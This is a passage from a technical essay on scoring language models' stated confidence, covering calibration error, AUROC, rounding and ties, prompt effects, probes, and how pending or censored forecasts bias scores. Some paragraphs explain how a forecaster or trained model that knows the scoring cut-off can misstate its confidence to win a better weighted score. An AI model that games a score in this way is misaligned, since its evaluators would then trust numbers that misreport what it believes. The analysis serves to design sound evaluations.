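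A falling calibration error can be misleading, as estimates made during the work show. After a quarter of its steps, Claude Opus 4.5 estimated its chance of success at 58% on average, with an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.62. Halfway through, the average estimate had dropped to 37% and the ECE to 0.19, but the AUROC had also dropped, to 0.52. The average estimate had moved closer to the true success rate of 27%, but the estimates had become almost useless for deciding which attempts to stop.

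## Does a number written by a model behave like a probability?

Statisticians devised proper scoring rules for forecasters who want a good score. A language model writes "95%" as it writes any other text, by choosing likely next tokens, and it may write 95 only because that number often follows phrases like "my confidence is". Critics can therefore question whether the number is a probability and whether proofs about honest forecasters apply to it.

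The answer depends on whether we treat a proper score as an incentive or as a way to evaluate forecasts. If we treat it as an incentive, we can infer a forecaster's belief from the report only if the forecaster responds to the score. Evaluation requires only the algebra given earlier. Stating p instead of the true chance q worsens the Brier score by (p − q)² on average, whatever produced p. The score therefore measures how well the number works as a probability, but not whether the model had a better estimate that it failed to state. Calibration errors and AUROC also require no assumption about motives.

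Training a model on a proper score may not make the incentive reading apply, although in theory it should. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using Damani and colleagues' reward, which is correctness minus a Brier penalty. The calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model gave most of its answers one of a few high confidence values, with fewer than 5% below 50%, and it continued to do so. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two test sets than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

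This happens because reinforcement learning adjusts a model through the outputs it produces, so a number it almost never writes almost never earns a reward. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, and the model writes "95%" 99 times in 100 and "50%" once. Writing 50% lowers the expected penalty by 0.2025, but the training signal in its favour is only 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.2025, or about 0.002. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the signal would be about 25 times as strong. However, Damani and colleagues saw AUROC rise with the same reward, so the result seems to depend on the numbers a model writes at the start of training. When Wang, Luo and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on confidence values spread evenly over the scale, calibration and discrimination both improved under five training methods.

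### A few round numbers

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer exam questions, school mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most-used numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those were correct.

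Repeating the same number does not in itself worsen the Brier or log score, because each number is scored only against its own outcome. But about one in seven of Gemini's answers was wrong and had a stated confidence of 100%, which makes its average log penalty infinite. With confidence clipped at 99%, those answers alone add 0.66 nats to the average, and with clipping at 99.9% they add 0.99. For comparison, assigning every answer a confidence of 78%, Gemini's overall accuracy, would give a total log penalty of about 0.53. A ranking of models by log score would therefore depend heavily on how often each model writes "100" and on where the evaluator clips. Under the Brier score, the same wrong answers add only 0.14.

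Nearly empty bins have little weight in ECE, and the crowded ones give precise estimates. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 roughly 1,300 times, so its 85% success rate on those claims has a standard error of about one percentage point. Dai and Wang warn that ECE becomes unreliable when most bins are nearly empty, but the bigger problem is that the boundaries of the usual ten bins fall on round numbers, so the result can depend on which bin includes the boundary. Suppose a model states 85%, 90% and 95% for 100 claims each, of which 95, 80 and 85 are true. If the claims at 90% go into the bin from 80% to 90%, the errors at 85% and 90% cancel, and the ECE is 0.03. If they go into the top bin, the ECE is 0.10. Grouping claims by the exact number stated avoids this choice, and it is practical when a model uses so few numbers.

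AUROC gives half credit for ties, so a model that repeats one number for most claims gets a score closer to 0.5 than a model with the same knowledge that uses a finer scale. The six models still had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.88, so the effect was not overwhelming here.

### Joining the points of an accuracy-rejection curve

Ties do more damage in a related measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). The curve shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a user discards more of those with the lowest confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had the open model Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. A user could discard 23.6%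 of the answers and get 97.9% accuracy, or discard 39.7% and get 98.7%, but no confidence threshold would discard a share between those two.

Evaluators can join such points with straight lines, or with steps that hold accuracy constant until the next threshold. The choice reversed much of the ranking of five methods, averaged over four datasets:

| Source of confidence | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps |
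|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four sampled answers | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| One stated number | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated numbers for the two likeliest labels | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Average of four stated numbers | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Straight lines raise the score when answers are tied in confidence because, by convention, accuracy is 100% once the user has discarded every answer. Suppose 75% of a model's answers are correct and it gives all of them the same confidence, which is therefore uninformative. The area under a straight line from 75% to 100% is 0.875, which is 0.125 more than the area under steps. The steps give 0.75, the same score a random order would get on average.

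Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps. These are exactly right for the group with the highest confidence but slightly understate accuracy for the others, since a user can discard part of a tied group at random. Discarding 30% of the film-review answers that way would give an accuracy of about 98.2%, compared with 97.9% from the steps. AUROC already treats ties as if they were broken at random, and agreement among samples also ranks last on that measure, at 0.573.

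They also tried to break the ties using the model's token probabilities, replacing each digit of the stated number with the probability-weighted average of all ten digits. This produced at least 630 different values per dataset and raised the stepwise AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736, but the ECE hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234). They acknowledge that the method treats the two digits as independent. This can cause errors where the tens digit changes. If a model is evenly split between 89 and 90 and writes 90, the formula gives 85. The result is also no longer the number that users see.

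### Changing the scale or the prompt

Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for all seven models they compared. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Two features of the method weaken this evidence. Dai and Wang calculate both meta-d′ and d′ from confidence and correctness, a construction that led Cacioli to abandon the ratio. They also count a rating as high only if it lies above 90% or 95% of the range. On a scale from 0 to 5, only a 5 passes the 90% threshold, while on a scale from 0 to 20 both 19 and 20 do. The scales therefore split the answers at different points, and AUROC, which uses every threshold, would have made a fairer comparison.

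With the bottom of the scale raised to 60, the models still wrote numbers close to 100. To compare scales, an evaluator converts each number to its position between the two ends, so 90 on a scale from 60 to 100 becomes 75%. A model that wrote the same numbers on both scales would keep its AUROC, but its Brier score, log score and ECE would change.

Switching between decimals and percentages seems to matter less. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five small models were overconfident on difficult exam questions in both formats, and for four of them, their overconfidence changed by less than 0.10 between formats.

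If rewording a prompt changes the number a model gives for the same claim, the average Brier penalty across wordings equals the penalty for the average number plus the variance of the numbers. A standard deviation of ten percentage points adds 0.01 to the penalty, as much as the resolution term of the 87 conjectures. Averaging the numbers from several wordings removes this addition. Rewording changes AUROC only if it changes how the claims rank or which ones tie.

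The prompt can also determine whether stated confidence looks better than token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five small open models on four question sets. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed, and varied only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for the stated confidence. Changing the preceding text clearly reversed which of the two had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and there were also 8 clear reversals for ECE. A claim that stated confidence beats token probabilities is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports what text preceded the answer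 when the token probabilities were read.

Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. Stated confidence barely differed between correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and it changed with the wording of a correct answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of estimating confidence on eleven models and found a similar weakness. Most of the estimates stayed steady under rewording, but they also changed little when the answer's meaning changed.

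The usual measures can give good scores to confidence that ignores the answer. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues gave each question its own chance of a correct answer, spread evenly from 0 to 1. An estimator that always stated this chance, whatever the answer, had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such confidence would still show someone with one answer to each question which answers to check first, so Xia and colleagues go too far in calling it uninformative in practice. But it cannot help anyone choose between two answers to the same question. An AUROC calculated within each question would show this, because it would be 0.5.

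### When there is no number to score

A model sometimes fails to state its confidence in a form that a program can read. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* reports that one rewording of the question had this effect on Mistral-7B. Only one of its 500 responses to film-review sentences contained a readable number, and only 23 and 3 responses did on two other datasets. With other wordings, between 29% and 100% of its responses were readable. The study left out any combination of model, dataset and wording with less than 80% readable responses. Averaging over all wordings would have hidden the failure, because the resulting 60% to 70% would have looked acceptable.

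Dropping unreadable responses changes which claims the measures cover. If a model tends to produce unreadable responses to questions it cannot answer, all four measures will mainly reflect the easier questions. An evaluator can instead count each missing number as 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25 under the Brier score and 0.69 nats under the log score. An honest report's expected penalty is never higher than this, so a model cannot lower its expected penalty by leaving its confidence out.

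Substituting 50% for unreadable responses works less well for the other two measures, ECE and AUROC. It adds a group at 50% to the ECE that reflects the evaluator's choice, not the model's. Models seldom state less than 50%, so it also ranks unreadable responses near the bottom, which raises AUROC if most of them are wrong. Every score should therefore appear with the share of responses that were readable.

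### The probability of "yes" or confidence in the answer

For a yes-or-no question, a model can state the probability of "yes" or its confidence in the answer it chose. A 10% chance of "yes" is the same forecast as 90% confidence in "no". The Brier and log scores are identical for both, since the probability p and outcome y become 1 − p and 1 − y. ECE and AUROC can differ, because ECE depends on which claims share a number and AUROC depends on which claims rank higher.

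Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 90% chance and another 100 a 10% chance, and 90 of the first group and 10 of the second happen. When each event that happened is paired with each that did not, the event that happened has the higher probability in 8,100 pairs, the lower in 100, and the same in 1,800. The AUROC is (8,100 + 900)/10,000 = 0.90. If each forecast is instead converted to a yes-or-no answer and the confidence in that answer, every confidence is 90%, so every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied and the AUROC is 0.50. The forecaster predicts the events well, but its confidence doesn't help identify which of the 200 answers are wrong.

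The table adds two forecasters who state the same numbers with different results:

| True events at 90% and at 10% | Brier score | Signed error, "yes" / answer | ECE, "yes" / answer | AUROC, "yes" / answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 10 of 100 | 0.09 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.90 / 0.50 |
| 80 and 0 of 100 | 0.09 | +0.10 / 0 | 0.10 / 0 | 0.92 / 0.50 |
| 70 and 30 of 100 | 0.25 | 0 / +0.20 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.50 |

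The second forecaster leans towards "yes", but converting to confidence in the answer hides this because the errors at 90% and 10% cancel when both become 90% confidence. Lowering the original probabilities of "yes" by ten points would correct the lean and improve the Brier score to 0.08. The third forecaster's probabilities are too extreme at both ends, as in the earlier example. Of the two signed errors, only the one for answer confidence reveals this overconfidence. When claims are grouped by exact number, converting to answer confidence can lower the ECE but never raise it, because the conversion merges groups.

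An AUROC for whether events happen is therefore not comparable with one for whether answers are correct. The 0.714 for the conjectures measures how well the model predicted its own success, not how well it could tell true conjectures from false ones. The prompt also has to specify which probability the model should give. If a model answers "No, 30%" and means a 30% chance of "yes", an evaluator who reads this as 30% confidence in "no" will record a Brier score of 0.49 instead of 0.09 when the event does not happen.

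### Confidence in words

Many answers express confidence only in phrases such as "probably" or "it might be", not in numbers. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, compared such phrases with stated numbers and token probabilities across 80 models, using a difficult multiple-choice exam. A separate model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, scored how uncertain each response sounded. Overall, these scores had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than stated numbers or token probabilities.

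The result is encouraging for confidence stated in words, but the score depends on both the model and the judge. If the judge reads "probably" as 75%, the calibration it measures won't hold for a human reader who takes the word to mean 60%. Changing the numbers assigned to the phrases changes the Brier score, log score and ECE, but not AUROC, as long as the phrases keep their order and no two get the same number. Judges can also respond to something other than the hedging. Some of the smallest models followed the instructions badly, and the judge tended to rate their malformed responses as very uncertain. Many of those responses were wrong, so these models had surprisingly high AUROCs.

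In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) had two open models rate each word of their own translations, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels. They converted the labels to fixed, equally spaced values, from 0 for "very uncertain" to 1 for "very certain". The labels had an average ECE of 0.12 for one model and 0.09 for the other, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for the numbers.

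This does not show that the models judged their accuracy better when they used words. The random baseline's results suggest that only about one token in twenty was wrong, so a constant 95% would have had an ECE near zero. The diagrams also show that the models underestimated their accuracy, and counting "very certain" as 100% helps to correct that. When Marashian and colleagues used the ratings to find mistranslated words, the labels were the best method for one model and, apart from random guessing, the worst for the other.

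If a prompt gives a numerical range beside each phrase, as with the ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain" mentioned earlier, the model at least receives the same mapping from phrases to numbers the evaluator uses. Otherwise, the evaluator should set the mapping before seeing any outcomes.

### Do models represent more than they state?

Researchers can test whether a model contains better information than its stated confidence by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes while processing text to predict whether its answer is correct. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) did this for Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Forecasts stated with 93% confidence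 were right 70% of the time.

However, the AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.756 and 0.758. The probe had learned from thousands of known outcomes how often the model was right, while the stated numbers had not been corrected in this way. Recalibrating them on the same outcomes might have closed most of the gap. For this model, the title's claim that forecasters know more than they say has little support.

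The evidence is stronger for two general-purpose models the team also tested. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. Recalibrating stated confidence with an increasing curve could not produce this gain. After the team removed cases in which the model's reasoning had already revealed its answer or probability, the probe still had an advantage of 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the advantage in the remaining cases was 0.055, and the interval just included zero. Even a clear advantage shows only that a classifier can extract the information; the model may be unable to use it to write a better number.

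Stated confidence is also only loosely connected to the reasoning that precedes it. When Sarfati and colleagues made a larger forecaster from the same family answer without reasoning first, its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it had reasoned, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across questions. In the translation study, Marashian and colleagues found little or no correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities.

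These findings count against treating a stated number as a readout of the model's internal state, but not against scoring it. If GLM-4.5-Air states 90% and is wrong half the time, users who rely on that number are misled, regardless of what a probe might have shown. However, none of the measures can distinguish a model that lacked the information from one that had it but failed to state it.

### Do a model's decisions follow its stated confidence?

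If a person claims to be 60% sure but bets as if certain, we have reason to doubt the 60%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to language models. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and declining to answer scored zero. With confidence c, answering has expected value c − (1 − c)λ, so it is worthwhile only if c is at least λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is 91% for a penalty of 10 points and 99% for a penalty of 100.

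The models answered almost every question at every penalty, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. On a set of very hard expert questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 51%, and its choices matched the threshold rule only 19% of the time. Its stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose, which is appropriate because a probability of being correct should not depend on the penalty for a mistake. The study presents this as another failure to take penalties into account, but the failure was in the model's decisions about whether to answer.

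Applying the rule to the stated numbers afterwards improved the results of all ten models on these questions. GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. The gain shows that the stated numbers were often low enough for the rule to prevent a penalized answer, but not that they could be used to pick out the questions worth answering.

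When someone else reads the number and makes the decision, the model's own choices don't matter, and a proper score with suitable weights still measures the expected loss. But if the model is an agent that decides for itself whether to continue, an evaluator has to score its decisions as well, because it could have excellent Brier, ECE and AUROC values and still act on answers it rates at 50%.

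## Which forecasts may be scored while others are pending?

By 1 September, the model in the conjecture study had solved nine of the 87 problems and other people had closed three. An evaluator who scored only these 12, and not the 75 still open, would have reported a success rate of 75%, above the model's average stated confidence of 62%. The model would have looked too cautious. The study avoided this because all its problems had the same deadline.

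Most collections of forecasts have no common deadline. If a model answers new questions every week, some of its forecasts are settled at any given time and others are pending. Scoring the settled ones while waiting for the rest is biased when the forecasts are about events that can happen at any time before a deadline. Such a forecast can settle early only if the event happens, so the outcomes that arrive early are all true.

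Lehmann calls this surprisingly-early bias and demonstrated it with a simulation of 100,000 independent events. Each event had a random deadline, and the forecaster knew the exact probability that it would happen by then. Lehmann checked the forecaster's calibration at ten dates. At the first nine, events had happened more often than the forecasts implied. At the last, when all deadlines had passed, the forecasts matched the observed frequencies.

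The bias also appears in real data. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 settled events from Metaculus. Of these events, 35 had deadlines after the collection date, including a question on whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency at a given stated probability by 1.47 percentage points. Lehmann found the shift statistically significant but noted that it could not have been negative, because all 35 events had happened. If about 30% of the other events had happened, adding these 35 would raise the overall share by 1.2 points, which is close to the shift Lehmann found.

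The bias reverses for events that can be ruled out early but not confirmed early, such as a team staying unbeaten all season. It doesn't affect elections and other events with a fixed date.

### Two hundred forecasts under four rules

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 200 independent events a 20% chance of happening within twelve months. Suppose also that the hazard, which is the risk per day for an event that has not happened yet, is constant. Each event then has a √0.8, or 89.4%, chance of not happening in the first six months. If it has not happened by then, it has the same chance of not happening in the next six.

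Half of the forecasts are twelve months old and half are six months old. On average, 20 of the 100 older events have happened and 80 have missed their deadline. Of the 100 newer ones, 10.6 have happened and 89.4 are pending. An evaluator could treat them in four ways:

| Rule | Counted as true | Total counted | Share true | Brier score | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score everything settled | 30.6 | 110.6 | 27.6% | 0.206 | 0.61 |
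| Count pending forecasts as false | 30.6 | 200 | 15.3% | 0.132 | 0.43 |
| Score only passed deadlines | 20 | 100 | 20.0% | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Weight by the inverse probability of being observed | 40 | 200 | 20.0% | 0.160 | 0.50 |

Scoring every forecast that has settled so far makes a perfect forecaster look too cautious. It can also hide a fault, because someone who stated 27.6% for every event would appear perfectly calibrated and would beat the perfect forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.200 against 0.206 (lower is better). A developer who trained a model on outcomes as they came in would teach it the same mistake.

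Counting pending forecasts as false makes the same forecaster look overconfident on a reliability diagram, but it makes the Brier score better than it should be. A forecaster who knows only that each event has a 20% chance can expect a score of 0.160 at best once all the outcomes are in, yet this rule gives 0.132. A 20% forecast scores only 0.04 if the evaluator counts it as false. About one in ten of the pending events will still happen before the deadline, and those forecasts will score 0.64 each, so the average for pending forecasts will rise to 0.103.

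Counting pending forecasts as false improves the Brier score only when the stated probabilities are low. If each event had an 80% chance and the forecaster said so, the same practice would worsen the score from 0.160 to 0.234.

Lehmann recommends scoring only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. This gives the right answer here, but it discards known outcomes, including the 10.6 newer events that have already happened.

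### Weighting by the chance of being observed

The last rule in the table comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown. Survival analysts call an outcome censored if observation stopped before it was settled. They compensate by giving more weight to the cases they did observe.

Let d be the deadline, measured from the date of the forecast, and let G(t) be the chance that the evaluator has followed a forecast for at least time t. An event that happens at time t enters the record with probability G(t), so the evaluator divides its penalty by G(t). Recording a "no" requires following the forecast to the deadline, so its penalty is divided by G(d). Pending forecasts contribute nothing. The inverse-probability-weighted Brier score is the sum of these contributions divided by the number of all forecasts, including the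 pending ones:

- (1 − p)²/G(t) for an event observed at time t, no later than the deadline
- p²/G(d) for an event observed not to have happened by the deadline
- 0 for a pending forecast

To find the expected score, let f(t) be the probability density of the event's time, so that f(t) adds up to q, the chance of the event, between 0 and d. If the length of follow-up is independent of the event's time, an event at time t is observed with density f(t)G(t). The weights then cancel:

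∫ f(t)G(t) × (1 − p)²/G(t) dt + (1 − q)G(d) × p²/G(d) = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

The right-hand side is the ordinary expected Brier score, which is lowest at p = q.

In the example, the evaluator has followed every forecast for six months but only half of them for twelve. The 21.1 events from the first six months therefore have a weight of 1, while the 9.4 later events and the 80 forecasts whose event had not happened by the deadline have a weight of 2. The weighted total is 40 true claims out of 200. This share has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 4.0 when the evaluator scores only forecasts whose deadlines have passed. Matching that precision with passed deadlines alone would take about 30 more settled forecasts.

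The method fails if G(d) is zero. Nobody has followed the 2008 earthquake forecasts for 30 years, so no weight can make up for the missing "no" outcomes before 2038. If G(d) is small but not zero, a few cases can dominate the score. When only one forecast in 100 has reached its deadline, each "no" counts a hundred times. Evaluators can cap the weights, but this biases the score.

Weighting fails in a more surprising way when evaluators know exactly how long they have followed each forecast, as they often do. In *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, Kvamme and Borgan (2019) study data in which every case has a known cut-off date. If the weights use each case's own date, the chance of observation at any time is either 0 or 1. Every observed case then has a weight of 1, which is the same as scoring everything settled. A forecast whose deadline is after the cut-off can be scored only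 if it has already resolved "yes", so stating 100% gives the lowest expected penalty.

Average weights correctly estimate an honest forecaster's score, but a forecaster who can work out the cut-off, and so knows which forecasts will still be pending, has an incentive to misstate its confidence. In the example, a forecaster who knew the scoring date could state 100% for the newer events and 15.5% for the older ones. Its expected weighted score would be 0.124, compared with 0.160 for the honest forecaster, and lower scores are better.

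Training can produce a model that exploits this even if nobody intends it. Kvamme and Borgan trained two neural networks to predict when customers of the music service KKBox would cancel. One method used the information that some customers had not cancelled yet, while the other dropped those customers from the data when their follow-up ended and so overestimated cancellations. With standard weights, the second network had the better Brier score at long horizons, but the first did better when only customers whose follow-up reached the horizon were scored.

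Kvamme and Borgan call that last method the administrative Brier score. It is the same as Lehmann's rule for passed deadlines. It remains proper when the forecaster knows every cut-off date, and it requires no estimate of G.

Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) claim in *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* that the weighted Brier score can be improper even when G is known exactly, if some events never happen and some cases never reach a cut-off. But their formula appears to leave out cases with neither an event nor a cut-off. If the evaluator has followed such a case past the deadline, it is a settled "no" and belongs in the score. Including it restores the result derived above. In practice, an evaluator must not drop a question merely because neither the event nor a cut-off ever occurred.

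### A log score for pending forecasts

A pending forecast still provides some information, because we know the event has not happened yet. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) uses this information by cutting off the forecast in the same way as the observation.

Suppose the forecaster states a whole distribution for the event's time, with density f(t) and a probability S(c) that the event has not happened by time c. An evaluator who has followed the forecast up to c either saw the event at some time t or knows that it did not happen by c. The log score for censored data is

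−ln f(t) if the event happened at time t, and −ln S(c) if it had not happened by c.

For any fixed c, this is an ordinary log score over everything the evaluator could have seen, so the true distribution has the lowest expected penalty. This also holds for an average over values of c, as long as c is independent of the event's time. No weights are needed, and a forecaster who knows the scoring date gains nothing by misreporting.

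We can apply this to the 200 forecasts by dividing the year into halves. The honest forecaster gives 10.6% to the first half, 9.4% to the second and 80% to no event within the year. The penalty for a newer forecast is −ln 0.106 if the event has happened and −ln 0.894 if it is pending. Over all 200 forecasts, the honest forecaster's expected penalty is 0.488 nats, compared with 0.500 for someone who spread 27.6% over the year at a constant hazard. The honest forecaster therefore ranks first, whereas scoring every settled forecast had ranked the other forecaster first.

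"20% within twelve months" is no longer a sufficient answer, because it does not give S, the probability that the event has not yet happened, at six months. The evaluator can assume a constant hazard, as Lehmann suggests for the earthquake forecasts. A 10% risk over 30 years would then mean a risk of about 6% over the first 18 years. But if the observed frequency differed from 6%, either the forecast or the assumption could be wrong.

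Cutting off the forecast does not improve the Brier score for a single deadline. Every forecast scores zero before that deadline, so only passed deadlines affect the comparison.

Weighting a score with information from the forecast itself is also risky. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proves that certain versions of the Brier and log scores are proper if their weights come from the true distribution of event times. Evaluators do not know that distribution, so they may substitute the one the forecaster stated. Jonkers and colleagues tested such substitutes in simulations, comparing the true forecast with four designed to exploit the weights. The true forecast ranked last of the five on the substitute Brier scores.

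### Delays that depend on the question or the outcome

These corrections all fail if the delay is related to the outcome in a way the evaluator cannot see. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give the example of a cancer study whose records omit the grade of each tumour. Patients with advanced tumours both relapse and drop out sooner, so the patients who remain are healthier than those who left and cannot represent them.

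If the records did include the grade, the evaluator could calculate G separately for each grade. Independence only has to hold among cases with the same known features. For a language model's forecasts, these features might include the topic, the lead time and the source of the question.

Lillelund and colleagues propose a score for cases where this is not enough. It fills in each missing event time using an assumed formula for how the event's time and the cut-off depend on each other. Across 12 datasets with artificially added dropout, the score's error was 12–16% lower on average than with inverse-probability weights. But the evaluator must choose the strength of the dependence, and in simulations the true strength did not always give the smallest error. The score tended to be too high, and assuming too much dependence partly offset this. Jonkers and colleagues note that an evaluator generally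 cannot determine the size of the distortion from the observed data.

Scoring only settled forecasts can bias the results even after the deadline if the platform takes longer to record "no" than "yes", or the reverse. Suppose 20 of 100 events happen, and the platform records each "yes" within a day but has recorded only half of the "no" outcomes a week after the deadline. Of the 60 forecasts settled by then, 20 are "yes", which is 33% instead of the true 20%. The evaluator can avoid this by waiting until the platform has recorded every outcome with that deadline.

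Sometimes the model's own decisions determine which outcomes become known. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) mentions lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Similarly, if an AI agent attempts only tasks it expects to complete, nobody learns whether it would have completed the others. Waiting longer does not help in either case, because the loan or attempt was never made.

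The weighting method also fails when the questions change over time. The weights in the example use the older forecasts to represent the newer ones. Suppose the 100 newer events each have a 40% chance of happening and the forecaster states 40%. After six months, about 23 have happened and none has settled as false. A reliability diagram would show that forecasts of 40% always come true, and no weight could correct this, because the evaluator has not yet followed any such forecast to its deadline. The weighted Brier score for all 200 forecasts would be 0.167, although the expected final score is 0.200.

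Scoring only forecasts whose deadlines have passed would still give the correct 0.160 for the older events. It would leave the newer ones unmeasured, which is a real limitation if users now ask different questions. Lehmann points out that survival analysis usually concerns a population, such as patients or machine parts, whereas a forecasting dataset can consist of unrelated events. This makes it harder to justify letting one forecast represent another.

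### AUROC with missing outcomes

Ranking measures have an advantage here, because AUROC does not depend on the base rate. If outcomes go missing at random among the false claims, the remaining false claims have the same distribution of confidence, so the expected AUROC does not change.

Prati and de Faria make a related point about recall, the share of true cases that a classifier detects, and specificity, the share of false cases that it correctly rejects. If only the base rate changes, recall and specificity stay the same, but overall accuracy usually changes. AUROC also stays the same, because it summarises recall and specificity over all possible thresholds.

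Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 100 events a 50% chance and another 100 a 10% chance. All 60 true outcomes are known, but half of the 140 false ones are missing at random:

| Measure | All outcomes known | Half of the false outcomes missing |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pearson's r | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.13 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Missing outcomes leave AUROC unaffected only if the chance that an outcome is known does not vary with stated confidence, both among true claims and among false claims. Scoring forecasts as events happen breaks this condition because more likely events tend to happen sooner. With a constant hazard, among events that happen within a year, 59% of those that had a 50% chance of doing so happen in the first six months, compared with 51% of those that had a 10% chance. Early "yes" outcomes therefore include too many high-confidence claims.

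The resulting bias in AUROC can be small. If the 200 forecasts are a year old and the evaluator adds 200 similar ones that are six months old, scoring every settled forecast raises AUROC only from 0.738 to 0.741, although ECE rises from 0 to 0.08. The AUROC bias grows when most forecasts are very recent and some events are very likely. With 200 year-old forecasts and 2,000 month-old ones, half at 90% and half at 10%, AUROC would be 0.92 instead of 0.90.

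Mixed deadlines can distort AUROC more. Suppose 200 identical events each have a 20% chance of happening in any year. The forecaster gives 20% to the 100 with a one-year deadline and 59% to the 100 with a four-year deadline. After one year, 20 events in each group have happened, but only the first group has events that resolved false, because the second group's deadline hasn't passed. AUROC is 0.75 then and falls to 0.70 once all the deadlines have passed. An evaluator who wants a reliable AUROC should therefore compute it only on forecasts whose deadlines have passed, as with the other measures, even though missing outcomes affect it less.

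### Rewards that depend on when the outcome arrives

The bias discussed so far comes only from the evaluator's choice of data, with the forecasts held fixed. Delay can also change what forecasters state. A proper score stops being proper if its weight depends on the outcome, and both scoring formulas and impatience can produce such weights.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found the problem in a score used by Good Judgment Open and similar sites. Forecasters can revise their probabilities while a question is open, and the site averages their daily Brier scores over that period. If the event happens early, the question closes early, so the first few days count for more of the average.

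In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and settles as false. The forecaster states p for two weeks and 0% afterwards. The first two weeks are the whole life of the question if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if the event does not. The expected score is therefore

0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p².

The expected score is lowest, at 0.026, for a stated probability of 74%, even though the true probability is 10%. The honest report of 10% has an expected score of 0.081. Dividing by the question's full scheduled length removes the incentive to overstate the probability, because the two weeks then have the same weight whether or not the question closes early.

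Impatience has a similar effect even when the scoring formula is proper. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster who was predicting whether the US government would bring an antitrust case against a large technology company within four years. The forecaster wrote that a "yes" would earn many points, but a "no" would probably come so late that the points would no longer matter.

Hoga and Lehmann calculated how much such a forecaster gains by exaggerating. Let q be the chance that the event happens by the deadline and q₁ the chance that it happens early. If the forecaster values an early reward 1 + r times as much as a late one, the Brier penalty has the extra weight only when the event happens early. The best report is then

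p = (q + rq₁)/(1 + rq₁).

For the events in the earlier example, q is 20% and the chance of an event in the first six months is 10.6%. A forecaster who values a reward in that period 10% more than a later one should state 20.8%, and one who values it 50% more should state 24%. If the only outcome that can be known early is that the event won't happen, the forecaster has an incentive to understate its probability.

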